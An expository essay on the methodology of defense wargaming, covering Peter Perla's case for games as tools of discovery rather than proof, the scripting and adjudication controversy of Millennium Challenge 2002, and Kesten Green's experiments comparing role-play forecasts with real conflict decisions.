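# What wargames can and cannot show: the debate over method in defense analysis

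## What a wargame is, and why Peter Perla called it a tool for discovery

A wargame is a model of conflict, played without real forces, whose course depends on the decisions of players on opposing sides. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans and study wars that have not happened. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, traces the practice from the Kriegsspiel of a Prussian lieutenant, von Reisswitz, to the games at the US Naval War College. Admiral Chester Nimitz remarked that, because of those games, nothing in the Pacific war had come as a surprise except the kamikazes. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had analysts play a commercial board game, Gulf Strike, repeatedly to get some idea of the months ahead.

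In *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses*, Perla and Barrett (1985) reported that they increasingly heard people in the American defense world say "We proved that in the wargame." Peter Perla was a statistician at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research center that works for the US Navy, and Raymond Barrett was a naval officer. They thought the phrase rested on a misunderstanding, and Perla spent much of the next four decades explaining what wargames do instead of proving things.

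### One move in an imagined game

Suppose a navy wants to know whether it could keep tankers moving through a strait that a hostile neighbor threatens to close. Two teams of officers sit in separate rooms. One plays Blue, the sponsor's own side, which here is the navy and its government. The other plays Red, the opposing force, which here is the neighbor. The control cell, which many writers call the white cell, is the staff who sit between the teams, run the game and rule on what happens.

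Blue orders two destroyers to lead a convoy through at night. Red has mines and submarines, and Blue has spent the morning preparing for both. Red leaves them in port and sends soldiers to board a tanker that is still loading at a pier on its side of the water. The control cell takes both orders and uses a table of detection ranges and a throw of the dice to determine that the convoy gets through untouched. No table covers the boarding, so an umpire judges that it succeeds and that by noon insurers have withdrawn cover from every ship in the strait. Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' moves, whether by rules, by computer model or by the judgement of umpires. Blue's convoy is intact, but no more tankers will sail, and Blue must decide how to respond. The teams carry on like this for perhaps three days. A play is one complete run with one set of players.

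Red could board the tanker because the game allowed free play, meaning each side may choose any action its role and resources permit. Under scripting, the control cell fixes an event or outcome regardless of what the players decide, either in advance or by order during the game. Scripting can be legitimate, since a game for training convoy crews has to reach the convoy. But it is misleading to cite a scripted outcome later as if the players had produced it. Critics make this charge about Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the control cell refloated a fleet that Red had sunk.

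Defense analysts have two other ways to study a war without fighting it. In an exercise, real forces practice operations, with ships putting to sea and crews running drills. Operations analysis is the mathematical study of military problems, usually without human players.

Any of these can go wrong as evidence in two separate ways. Suppose the navy runs the strait game with twenty pairs of teams and gives half the Blue teams a new surveillance drone. The experiment has internal validity if the drone, and not some difference between the teams, caused any difference in their play. It has external validity if the result holds outside the game, with real commanders in a real strait. A carefully run experiment can have internal validity but lack external validity. Perla and Barrett were mainly concerned with external validity when they defined a wargame's validity as the extent to which its processes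 and results represent real problems, as opposed to artificial ones that exist only because people are playing a game.

### Perla's case for the wargame

Perla's book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) became the standard work on the subject. Its definition, which Murphy quotes, has the elements of the imagined game above: a model or simulation of warfare, no actual forces, players who represent opposing sides, and a sequence of events that affects their decisions and depends on them. Perla wrote that without human players there may still be a model, but there is no game. In *So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar* (2008), he dropped the ban on real forces because he had come to think that some of the live training at the US Army's National Training Center was a true wargame. He kept the requirement that people make decisions and live with the consequences.

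Perla argued from that emphasis on decisions that a wargame is not analysis, that it is not real, and that nobody can duplicate it. He had already worked out these points with Barrett in 1985, and he repeated them for decades.

The claim that a wargame is not analysis needs explaining, because games and operations analysis often use the same mathematical models. In *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, Perla and Branting (1986) compare a wargame with a campaign analysis, the kind of study that most resembles one. The analysts set out a sequence of engagements and calculate the expected outcome of each. If one side has done something foolish, they change its strategy and run the sequence again, until they are satisfied that both sides are fighting about as well as they can. The printed result may look just like the record of a wargame, but the analysts have made all the decisions beforehand,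 corrected the bad ones and averaged out luck. "There are no Chancellorsvilles in campaign analysis," Perla and Branting write, referring to the 1863 battle in which Robert E. Lee divided a smaller army in the face of a larger one and won.

In a wargame, a model's results are inputs to the players' decisions. When a dice roll sinks a destroyer, analysts want to learn what the admiral does next and why. A game is therefore the wrong tool for anyone who mainly wants the numbers. Perla and Barrett point out that an analyst with good models can run them as often as necessary in an office, while a game built on poor models may produce misleading evidence at greater expense.

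Wargames differ greatly from war, since nobody dies, radios seldom fail, the enemy seldom jams them, and players go home at the end of the week. Perla (2007), in *Wargaming and analysis*, complained that professionals tended to remember that a game is not real when its results went against their political position, and to forget it when the results supported them. He thought that games reproduce the intellectual part of command (weighing reports, revising a plan, choosing what to delegate) fairly well, but not its strain.

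An analyst can rerun a computer simulation a thousand times and change only the random numbers, a procedure called Monte Carlo. A wargame can't be repeated this way because returning players remember the last game, and replacing them changes the most important part of the game. Perla's 2008 essay compares a single play to one run of a psychological experiment, which has modest value.

### The cycle of research

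To supply the many things wargames lack, Perla proposed what he called the cycle of research, in which analysts apply wargames, exercises and operations analysis in turn to the same problem. Perla and Branting work through an example from their own time, whether American carrier groups could operate in a particular sea against Soviet submarines.

Analysts first use the known performance of sensors and weapons to calculate, for instance, the probability that the defenders kill an attacking submarine before it can fire on a carrier. They also find out which of their assumptions affect that probability most. A wargame then adds people to those models, including civilians in the role of political leaders. In the game, the government may hesitate to send the carriers at all or change the rules of engagement halfway through, or Red may interpret the deployment differently from how Blue intended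 it. Any of these can matter more than the range of a sonar. Crews then try the revised idea in an exercise at sea, where they discover which maneuvers are harder than they looked and observers can measure some of the quantities that the analysts had to assume. The analysts put those measurements into their models, and the cycle repeats.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Analysis has trouble with human choice. A wargame has no independent source of physical facts. An exercise uses real ships, but it restricts commanders' decisions for safety and training reasons and costs vastly more than a game. In this scheme, the wargame's role is to raise questions for others to answer. Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling the Iron Dice*, credit this combination of technical research, fleet exercises and Naval War College games with preparing the US Navy's leaders for the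 Second World War. They were replying to Jon Compton, a Pentagon official who wanted the organizations that run wargames to take charge of the whole cycle. They argued that this job belongs to the Department of Defense, which makes the decisions and pays for the research. Perla (2022), in *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning*, extended the idea from research to officer education.

The scheme's practical weakness is that a wargame's questions are useful only if someone follows them up, and a sponsor who has just watched three absorbing days of play may feel they already have the answers.

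### Discovery and prediction

A discovery here is a possibility, a difficulty or a hidden assumption that the people involved had not considered and can then check by other means. A prediction is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. When Red boards the tanker at the pier, Blue's staff learn of an option. Whether it is a real one depends on the pier, the guards and insurance law, which they can look into next week. It matters little for this purpose whether the officer who thought of it resembles the neighbor's president, but Red would have to behave as the neighbor would for the game to predict that the neighbor will board a tanker.

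Perla and Barrett saw wargames as tools for discovery. They wrote that a game can show how a new tactic and the enemy's reactions to it affect each other, but not that the tactic has a 90 percent chance of success. A good analyst of a game therefore works like a historian, trying to learn why people decided as they did. Murphy identifies this reasoning as what the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction, which means proposing the hypothesis that would best explain facts that seem unrelated. The hypothesis still has to be tested. Unlike Perla, Murphy holds that games can provide part of that test, a claim that is part of the debate over making games more scientific.

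*Wargaming for the Purpose of Knowledge Development* (2022), by Vatne, Guttelvik and colleagues, gives examples of discovery from a working research office. Games about allied courses of action exposed gaps in the analysts' knowledge of certain operations and systems, as well as shortcomings in the set of scenarios they had been relying on. These findings are topics for further research rather than forecasts.

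The best-known explanation of why a game is needed comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) reprints in part. Schelling grants that games are fun, that they concentrate the mind and that they let an official try out a policy without having to answer for it. He sets these benefits aside because ordinary analysis could, in principle, reach the same insights. But analysis cannot overcome what he calls an impossibility theorem, which is that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent can think of such things and will act on one of them.

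The point is hard to dispute, but it shows only that Blue needs another mind, which could be a sharp colleague who reads the plan outside a game. A game adds a Red player who wants to win, and Blue has to respond to Red instead of explaining the objection away. The theorem does not help with things that would occur to neither side, and there may be many of these if Red and Blue went to the same staff college.

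This bears on an old complaint about crisis games, in which players take the parts of governments in a confrontation. The complaint is that the player representing the Soviet Union is an American, so his decisions are evidence about Americans who have read about the Soviet Union. Such games were a specialty of RAND, the research corporation in California, and people there argued about their worth from early on. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) used three gaming experiments to compare decisions and the escalation of violence in games with those in real crises. That same year, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts through RAND's internal mail on the technique's strengths and weaknesses, with Schelling defending it (A Horse of Peas, *Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). In 1991 Levine thought the issues still relevant enough to republish the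 whole exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

The complaint seems right as an objection to prediction, but it has less force against Schelling's 1987 argument, which does not depend on the Red player being a good copy of anyone. In the same essay, Schelling writes at length about how governments communicate through their actions. President Kennedy used the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 to show Khrushchev what the United States intended, because he believed Khrushchev would ignore words. A Blue team that tries such a signal in a game and sees Red misread it learns that the signal can be misread, though not how Moscow would read it.

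Perla took the case for discovery further in his 2008 essay. He borrowed the term "black swan" from the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for an event that nobody could predict, that has enormous effects, and that people later convince themselves they could have foreseen. By definition, no game can forecast one, but Perla argues that games can prepare people by giving them practice with other kinds of surprises, followed by careful discussion of what went wrong. His favorite example is a round of InfoChess, a version of chess with rules for deception and reconnaissance. His team knew that one opponent was a rated player who would approach the board like a chess player, so they used information operations to hide Fool's Mate, the oldest trap in the game, and won in three or four moves.

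How much room a game leaves for discovery depends on its designer. Perla thought that when the designer builds a detailed model and treats the players as parts of it, most of what can happen is already in the model, which is based on the past. When the designer tells a strong story, it may surprise the players but seldom surprises the designer. He saw more promise for discovery in a sparse setting where the surprises come from the players, even though it limits the kinds of action they can take.

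Perla supports his psychological claim, that practice with one surprise helps with another, with the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's work on how people handle complex situations. He later acknowledged that the record of actual games is mixed. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) contrast the Navy's success between the wars with a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004, which did not seem to help the agency when Hurricane Katrina struck.

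### Why games persuade

Perla and ED McGrady, a game designer also at CNA, wanted to know why a game can change a person's mind when a report with the same content does not. Their answer draws on the theory of fiction. A reader of a good novel believes in its world for a while. On the psychological account they adopt, the mind accepts what it reads at once and sorts fact from invention a moment later, and it sorts less strictly when the reader has no need to act on the information. A player, by contrast, has to act inside the story on what it says, while keeping up a role in front of other people who are doing the same. The designer provides part of the narrative, and the players make the rest as they go. Perla and McGrady call this "story-living" and think it leaves traces closer to those of real experience than a book or a film can.

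The evidence is thin. In Perla and McGrady's main experiment, which did not involve wargames, students who had read a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. Perla and McGrady say that it "doesn't prove much". Hagen (2022), in *Learning (Better) From Stories*, notes that how narrative works in military games, and how it could be used to assess their educational value, remain open questions.

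If that account is right, it is awkward for anyone who wants to use games as evidence, because the mechanism works whether or not the story is true. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack, around the time the White House ran a wargame on the same subject in March 1998. He afterwards asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. By one report that Perla and McGrady cite, the novel had moved him more than anything he had learned from official sources.

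Perla and McGrady's cautionary example is Dark Winter, a June 2001 game in which two American research centers simulated a smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and other players had held offices relevant to a real outbreak. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten more. That figure, which Perla and McGrady regard as far too high, made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said he had determined from the wargame that the country was unprepared. The players' desperation owed a good deal to that one number, which they had not chosen, though the country may well have been unprepared. Other exercises later applied some of the same assumptions to other diseases.

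A game can also mislead through what its designers leave out. Perla and McGrady call the assumption that nothing embarrassing ever happens "the sanitary fantasy". In it, weapons work as promised and nobody on Blue's side misbehaves. They doubt that any designer of a game about the Iraq war would have included the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which did much to shape how the Arab world saw the United States. Letting Red act freely helps somewhat, but even expert Red teams are, in Perla and McGrady's words, "slaves to their own worldviews", and so are the umpires.

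Perla had already warned in the 1985 paper that good games create an illusion of reality, which is strongest for people with little operational experience. He said players should demand an explanation whenever events contradict their expectations. They have to do this after play, when the illusion has weakened a little. Alme and Hvidsten (2022), who studied educational wargames, conclude that students may fail to learn if they do not switch from experiencing the game to reflecting on it.

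### What five plays can show

Sponsors who distrust a single vivid play sometimes pay for several. How much that buys is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose that one Red team in ten would think of boarding the tanker and do it. The chance that a given play passes without a boarding is then 0.9. If five plays are independent of one another, the chance that all five pass without one is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59. The chance of seeing the move at least once is therefore

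1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41,

or 41 percent. More often than not, five plays will miss it.

Now suppose that five plays have gone by and nobody has boarded anything. How common could the move still be? The usual way to set a limit is to look for the frequency *p* at which five blanks in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

If no Red team makes a particular move in five plays of a game, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of Red teams that would make it is 45 percent. After a single play the bound is 95 percent, so a move's absence from one game rules out almost nothing. Lowering the bound to 10 percent takes 29 plays without the move. Perla and Barrett observed that sponsors seldom if ever repeat the largest strategic games under identical conditions.

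Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the plays are independent. Players who return for a second play remember the first. New players from the same service have had the same instructors and read the same assessments of Red. If the same umpire rules on every play, his hunches about insurance rates affect all five. Five plays that resemble one another in this way provide less information than five independent ones, so a rare move is even more likely to be missed.

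If Red boarded the tanker in thirty plays out of forty, then 75 percent of the teams drawn from this pool of officers chose to board under this scenario and these rules. That does not give the neighbor a 75 percent chance of boarding, because the neighbor has only one government and it was not drawn from the pool. For discovery the count hardly matters, since a single boarding is reason enough to send someone to look at the pier.

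## Millennium Challenge 2002: a dispute over scripting and adjudication

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed methods for the American services to use together, ran a three-week, $250 million test of a new way of fighting wars. Congress had ordered the test, Millennium Challenge 2002, which the command described in its final report as the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted. Some 13,500 personnel took part. Most of the fighting took place in 42 linked computer models, while real troops, ships and aircraft acted out parts of the campaign at nine sites in the United States. In Perla's terms, it was a wargame with an exercise attached, and much of the later trouble arose from combining the two.

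The command called its idea "rapid decisive operations". Myers (2002), one of the command's analysts, explained it in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. A headquarters would draw on an "operational net assessment", a body of knowledge that treats an enemy's forces, politics and economy as one connected system. It would use this assessment to plan "effects-based operations", which aim to change what enemy leaders are willing and able to do and rely less on wearing down their forces. The hypothesis was that an American force equipped in this way could quickly defeat a determined enemy in 2007.

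The enemy was a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Persian Gulf and held several disputed islands. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played him and led a Red team of 90. B. B. Bell, an Army lieutenant general, led the Blue team of 350.

Van Riper had played Red for the command before, in a 2001 game called Unified Vision, and had come away unhappy. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that the control cell told him during one engagement that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he received a promise that the next year's game would be honest and have free play. General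 Buck Kernan, who led the command, said much the same in public on the eve of Millennium Challenge: "The OPFOR has the ability to win here." (OPFOR is the opposing force, or Red.)

### From the first strike to the scripted surrender

Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) is the fullest account from Red's side. He finished it on August 12, three days before the event ended. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after the journalist Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested it.

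The first restriction on Red came before play began. The scenario skipped 17 days, during which Red had planned to lay mines and fire on American ships from merchant vessels. The control cell disallowed these attacks and let Blue's forces deploy unhindered. This removed part of Red's strategy but also put an American carrier group inside the Gulf, within Red's reach, on the first day.

On July 25 Blue issued a declaration with eight demands and gave Red until the morning of July 27 to comply. According to Zenko, the last demand was surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. On July 26 he flew a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait. The Bush administration had recently announced that it would strike threats preemptively, and Van Riper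 decided to strike first.

Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept their radios off. Speedboats packed with explosives attacked at the same time. The salvo overwhelmed the fleet's defenses, and within perhaps ten minutes Blue had lost its carrier and most of the ships around it. Bell later said that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

Retired General Gary Luck, who led the control cell, telephoned Kernan with the news. Paratroopers and marines around the United States were waiting to carry out a real landing that the simulated fleet was supposed to support. Kernan told the control cell to refloat the ships.

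Red faced more restrictions as the exercise went on. From the start, it could not begin any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the control cell lacked the staff to run Blue's side around the clock. The controllers rewrote this rule on July 28 and again on July 29. Zenko describes a truce in which neither side could attack at night, but Van Riper reproduces a July 29 message about the land battle that reads, "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may."

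Later on July 29 the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, on the grounds that Blue had not yet created the conditions for a landing and Red's forces in the models had to change to match the live events. One message that afternoon listed the surviving air-defense launchers that had their radars switched on, making them easy to find. In the first phase of the plan these launchers would "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If Blue still failed to destroy them, the controllers would turn them off. A second message that evening described "aligning numbers on the objectives" to produce suitable force ratios. According to Zenko, the control cell also forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down to become an adviser.

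Van Riper had also announced on July 29 that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused to allow it, saying that it did not fit the general's character as the designers had written it. When Red's acting commander asked again on August 1, the control cell refused again, this time saying that Blue's response would involve information classified above the level of the game.

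On August 5 the control cell found that Blue could not gather enough force to take all four disputed islands. It told Red to script a surrender on two of them so that Blue would only have to plan an attack on the other two. Blue had also failed to find the Red general in the models, so the controllers scripted his location from that day until a Blue raid killed him, as planned, on August 9.

### How the fleet came back

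Press accounts put Blue's losses in the first strike at 19 ships. Zenko includes five amphibious ships in that figure, while Van Riper's report counts four. Van Riper's table also separates ships destroyed from ships out of action, so some of the ships may not have been sunk.

A retired naval officer made the assessment behind Van Riper's figures. He had 30 years' experience in surface warfare and had run a training group that taught sailors to fight fires and control damage. The table lists hits and warhead weights, which suggests that he took the hits the simulation recorded and judged how much damage they would do to each ship. The control cell ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

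Van Riper writes that the control cell based its number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". On this account, the controllers decided Blue's losses by working back from the operations still scheduled. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator instead thought the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. The ruling was adjudication if the controllers believed the missiles would have missed, whether or not they were right, but scripting if they believed the fleet had to survive because a landing was due. Either reason could produce the same list of surviving ships, so anyone using the result as evidence needs a record of the reason.

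The simulation did have at least one serious fault, which Van Riper acknowledges in his report. In the linked models, Blue's missiles could not shoot down enemy missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer learned of this, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and counted again. Blue's losses fell by one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon press briefing on September 17, Kernan described two larger faults. The live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the American coast, clear of commercial traffic. The simulation moved their computer counterparts to match, which put the fleet just off Red's shore, although the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The model of the ships' self-defense systems was based on open-sea warfare and began attacking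 civilian traffic as soon as the controllers switched it on, so they switched part of it off.

If Kernan was right, the officer's recount did not fully correct the result. It dealt with air-launched missiles, while Red had also fired from land and from ships, and it could not correct for a fleet in the wrong place. But Kernan was unsure how much these faults mattered. When a reporter asked about the cruise missiles that had reportedly done most of the damage, he called the missing defenses "a possibility" and said he had been unable to assess what happened. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post very critical of Van Riper, accepts the two faults as a plausible explanation but notes that the command's 752-page final report does not attribute the loss to them. It is therefore unknown how many ships Red would have sunk in a sound simulation.

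Blue also benefited from rulings that did not involve refloating ships. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors of one kind than the Navy could have owned by 2007, and he warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of Blue's missile defense. On August 5 Blue bombed a store of chemical warheads, and the control cell ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and that nobody had died. In September Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said that what seems to have been the same strike would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians. Cash thought they should never have allowed it.

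### The command's defense

At the September briefing, Kernan mainly argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. In an exercise, he said, forces practice established doctrine with the equipment they have. Millennium Challenge was meant to examine ideas for the future, and it had to reach the events that would produce data on them. Red was free to think as it liked, but there were limits on what it could do. Kernan regretted using the term "free play".

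Kernan was right that time was limited. The transport aircraft for the landing were available for only 36 hours, and the services needed their forces back for real operations. In a real war, a commander who found a landing zone contaminated with a lasting chemical agent would wait or go elsewhere. Kernan could do neither, so he told Red that it could not use chemical weapons at that point.

This was at least the third explanation for the ban, after the general's character and the classification rules. Cash repeated the explanation about character, saying that using such weapons made no sense for the general his staff had invented. Van Riper says the profile he worked from clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons against an invasion of the mainland. Kernan also suggested that Van Riper had taken advantage of the timetable, since he "knew exactly when we were going to have to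 do certain things". Yet a few minutes earlier, Kernan had said that Van Riper missed the larger picture because he did not have access to some of those limits.

Cash added that Van Riper had confused the opposing force, which fights Blue, with a red team, which attacks a concept from the day someone starts writing it. The distinction is useful but does not answer Van Riper's complaint. If only people outside the game are free to attack the concept, Blue's victory is no evidence that the concept can survive an attack.

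Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, a permanent core of staff for joint headquarters and a group linking commanders with civilian agencies. Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist. Myers also conceded that the existing force could not conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale the command wanted. These statements are hard to reconcile with Zenko's statement that senior officials told the press that every major concept had been validated.

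Kernan was less convincing when he denied that the command had shaped the result. "We did not preconceive anything," he told reporters. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that it had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory.

### Resetting the game, restricting Red and validating a concept

Refloating the fleet was reasonable. Jones reports that about a fifth of the participants were in live training, and Zenko told him that their part could not have gone ahead realistically without the ships. Naval Gazing says that early Red victories followed by a reset are not unusual. A reset does not weaken the evidence if the staff treat the first result as a finding and the second run as a separate play with different starting conditions. Kernan said that if all the forces had been simulated by computer,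 he would have preferred to stop, reset and repeat a failed test until he had the data he needed.

The first strike showed that Blue's staff had missed the warning of an attack, a finding that holds even if the ship models were wrong and the strike would have sunk five ships rather than 19. Operational net assessment was supposed to reveal what an enemy was about to do. Cash, who could see both sides, said the concept was failing before Red fired a shot, because Blue's staff had no idea an attack was coming. Bell had sensed it from conversations with other commanders, and a Blue intelligence summary from mid-July had noted Red training consistent with a near-simultaneous strike on a major ship.

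A commentary that the U.S. Naval Institute published in October 2002 compared the affair to the game that Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In the traditional story, several Japanese carriers sank in the game, and the umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. Japan then lost its carriers in the battle. The commentary cites no source for the umpires' motive. Even if the story is true, the battle does not prove that the umpires misjudged the attack in the game, since a fleet can survive one attack and be destroyed by another. Their real mistake would have been letting the planners stop asking what they would do if they lost the carriers. Bell, by contrast, told Zenko that his defeat had taught everyone a great lesson, and he estimated that he went on to set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

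Some restrictions on Red were easier to justify than others. Barring Red from using a nerve agent on a landing zone during a 36-hour window protected training that the services could not reschedule. It also stopped Red from exploiting a deadline that no real enemy could have counted on. The island surrender did much more harm, because by ordering it the control cell lost the chance to find out why Blue was too weak to take all four islands. Van Riper saw three possible reasons: the designers might have made Red too strong, the net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the models might have left Red with more troops than it should have had. The second would have been a direct result about a concept under test.

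Van Riper graded each restriction by how much it would distort the assessment. He thought the confusion over changing night rules would distort it only slightly. He gave his harshest grade to the takeover of July 29, after which Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win.

That loss matters because a victory counts in favor of a concept only if it was more likely with a good concept than with a bad one. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the concept has an even chance of working. In a freely played game, Blue would win 80 percent of the time if it works and 40 percent of the time if it does not. After a Blue victory, the probability that the concept works should rise to

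(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

If the control cell guarantees the victory, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 both become 1 and the answer is 0.5, so the observer has learned nothing about the concept from the win.

The same problem can affect smaller successes within the game. At a review on August 1, Bell cited a planned special-operations raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the intelligence for the raid had come from the control cell, and staff later worked backward to tie it to the assessment's database. At the September briefing, Cash told reporters that the concept had persuaded Bell to go after a few individuals instead of using a much larger conventional force, apparently referring to the same operation.

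Some observations remain useful even when the enemy is scripted. During the landing, Blue's commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and subordinate commanders from an aircraft crossing the country, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. That is good evidence that the equipment could carry the traffic, whatever Red was doing, but not that it could withstand jamming. The two concepts that Kernan was ready to send forward also concerned how Blue organized itself, and they depended much less on an enemy who reacted than the two he held back.

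The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, was similarly divided after reviewing the game's results, though not its design or conduct. It was impressed by how quickly a small joint staff had turned an army corps headquarters into one that could command forces from all the services. It was not convinced that the event had revealed much new about effects-based operations, and its members had trouble understanding operational net assessment. They also complained that the command had not separated what happened in the game from its own opinions about it. The board wanted future experiments to be smaller and more frequent, to put discovery ahead of testing hypotheses, and to use aggressive Red teams at every step.

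## Role-play forecasts tested against real decisions: Kesten Green's experiments

Nobody can check Millennium Challenge against the war it simulated, because that war never took place. Most wargames share this problem, and Perla did not think games could predict in any case. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, avoided this problem by using real conflicts that had ended. He had students play the parties, then compared their decisions with those of the real parties.

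Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives role-played the managers of rival generators to learn how a newly divided market would behave. They ignored the results, which were too different from what they expected of their rivals. One manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Such stories are weak evidence because people tend to remember them for how they ended, so Green set out to count how often role-play forecasts matched real decisions.

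### How the experiments worked

Green chose disputes among a few parties with a lot at stake. An informed observer, often Green himself, wrote a description of each dispute that ran a page or two and ended before the decision. The observer usually changed the names so readers would not recognize the case. In a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria, for example, Syria became Midistan. A questionnaire then listed three to six decisions the parties might have reached.

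Some students read this material and ticked the decision they thought most likely, with no formal method. Green calls this unaided judgement. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study how parties should choose when each one's outcome depends on what the others choose, received the same material by email and answered in their own time. Other students acted out the conflict, which later papers call simulated interaction.

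For a pay dispute between nurses and a New Zealand health service, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read about their own roles before they read about the dispute. They wore badges with their characters' names, arranged their own meetings and could improvise as long as they stayed in role. Sides that had not settled after 30 minutes had to accept the mediator, as a new employment law then required. At the end, each player was given a list of possible decisions and marked the one that matched the group's. Players who ran out of time marked the one they thought they would have reached.

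This is close to a wargame without the combat, so no control cell has to rule on whether a missile hits its target.

Much of the method came from J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who had been running such sessions since the 1970s. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reported that 56 percent of role-play forecasts were right across five real situations, against 16 percent of opinions. He forecast one of the five before its outcome was known. In February 1982, before negotiations began, he wrote up a dispute between American football players and team owners. Role-players reached a strike in 60 percent of sessions, while only 27 percent of the people asked for an opinion expected one. That July, a Philadelphia newspaper printed Armstrong's prediction of a strike, well before the players walked out.

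### The results

Green's 2002 study covered six conflicts, and he took the role-play results for four of them from Armstrong. On average, 28 percent of forecasts from unaided judgement were correct, compared with 37 percent of those from game theorists and 64 percent of those from role-play. Picking from the lists at random would have given 27 percent.

The game theorists' lead over the students came from one case, in which players acted as directors of the drug company Upjohn and decided what to do after regulators recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. Nobody played the regulators. Game theorists were right 84 percent of the time and role-players 76 percent. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary published with Green's paper, Armstrong (2002) removed the case because the directors never met an opponent. On the other five conflicts, students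 judging alone scored 27 percent, game theorists 28 percent and role-players 61 percent.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) also left out Panalba and added three new conflicts. Before presenting the results in talks, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be. The median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for simulated interaction. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision, with the number of forecasts in parentheses.

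| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest (Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support) | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan (American football players demand a share of revenue) | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Distribution Channel (an appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets) | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
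| Telco Takeover (one telephone company bids for another) | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Zenith Investment (a steelmaker's managers consider new plants) | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Personal Grievance (an employee contests the grading of her job) | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Water Dispute (Iraq threatens to bomb a Syrian dam) | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses Dispute (nurses strike for higher pay) | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
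| Average | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

Green also expresses the gain as a reduction in error. In Distribution Channel, game theorists were right 23 percent of the time and wrong 77 percent. Simulated interaction was right 75 percent of the time and wrong 25 percent, so the share of error it removed was

(77 − 25) / 77 = 0.68,

or 68 percent. Over the eight conflicts, the reduction averaged 47 percent.

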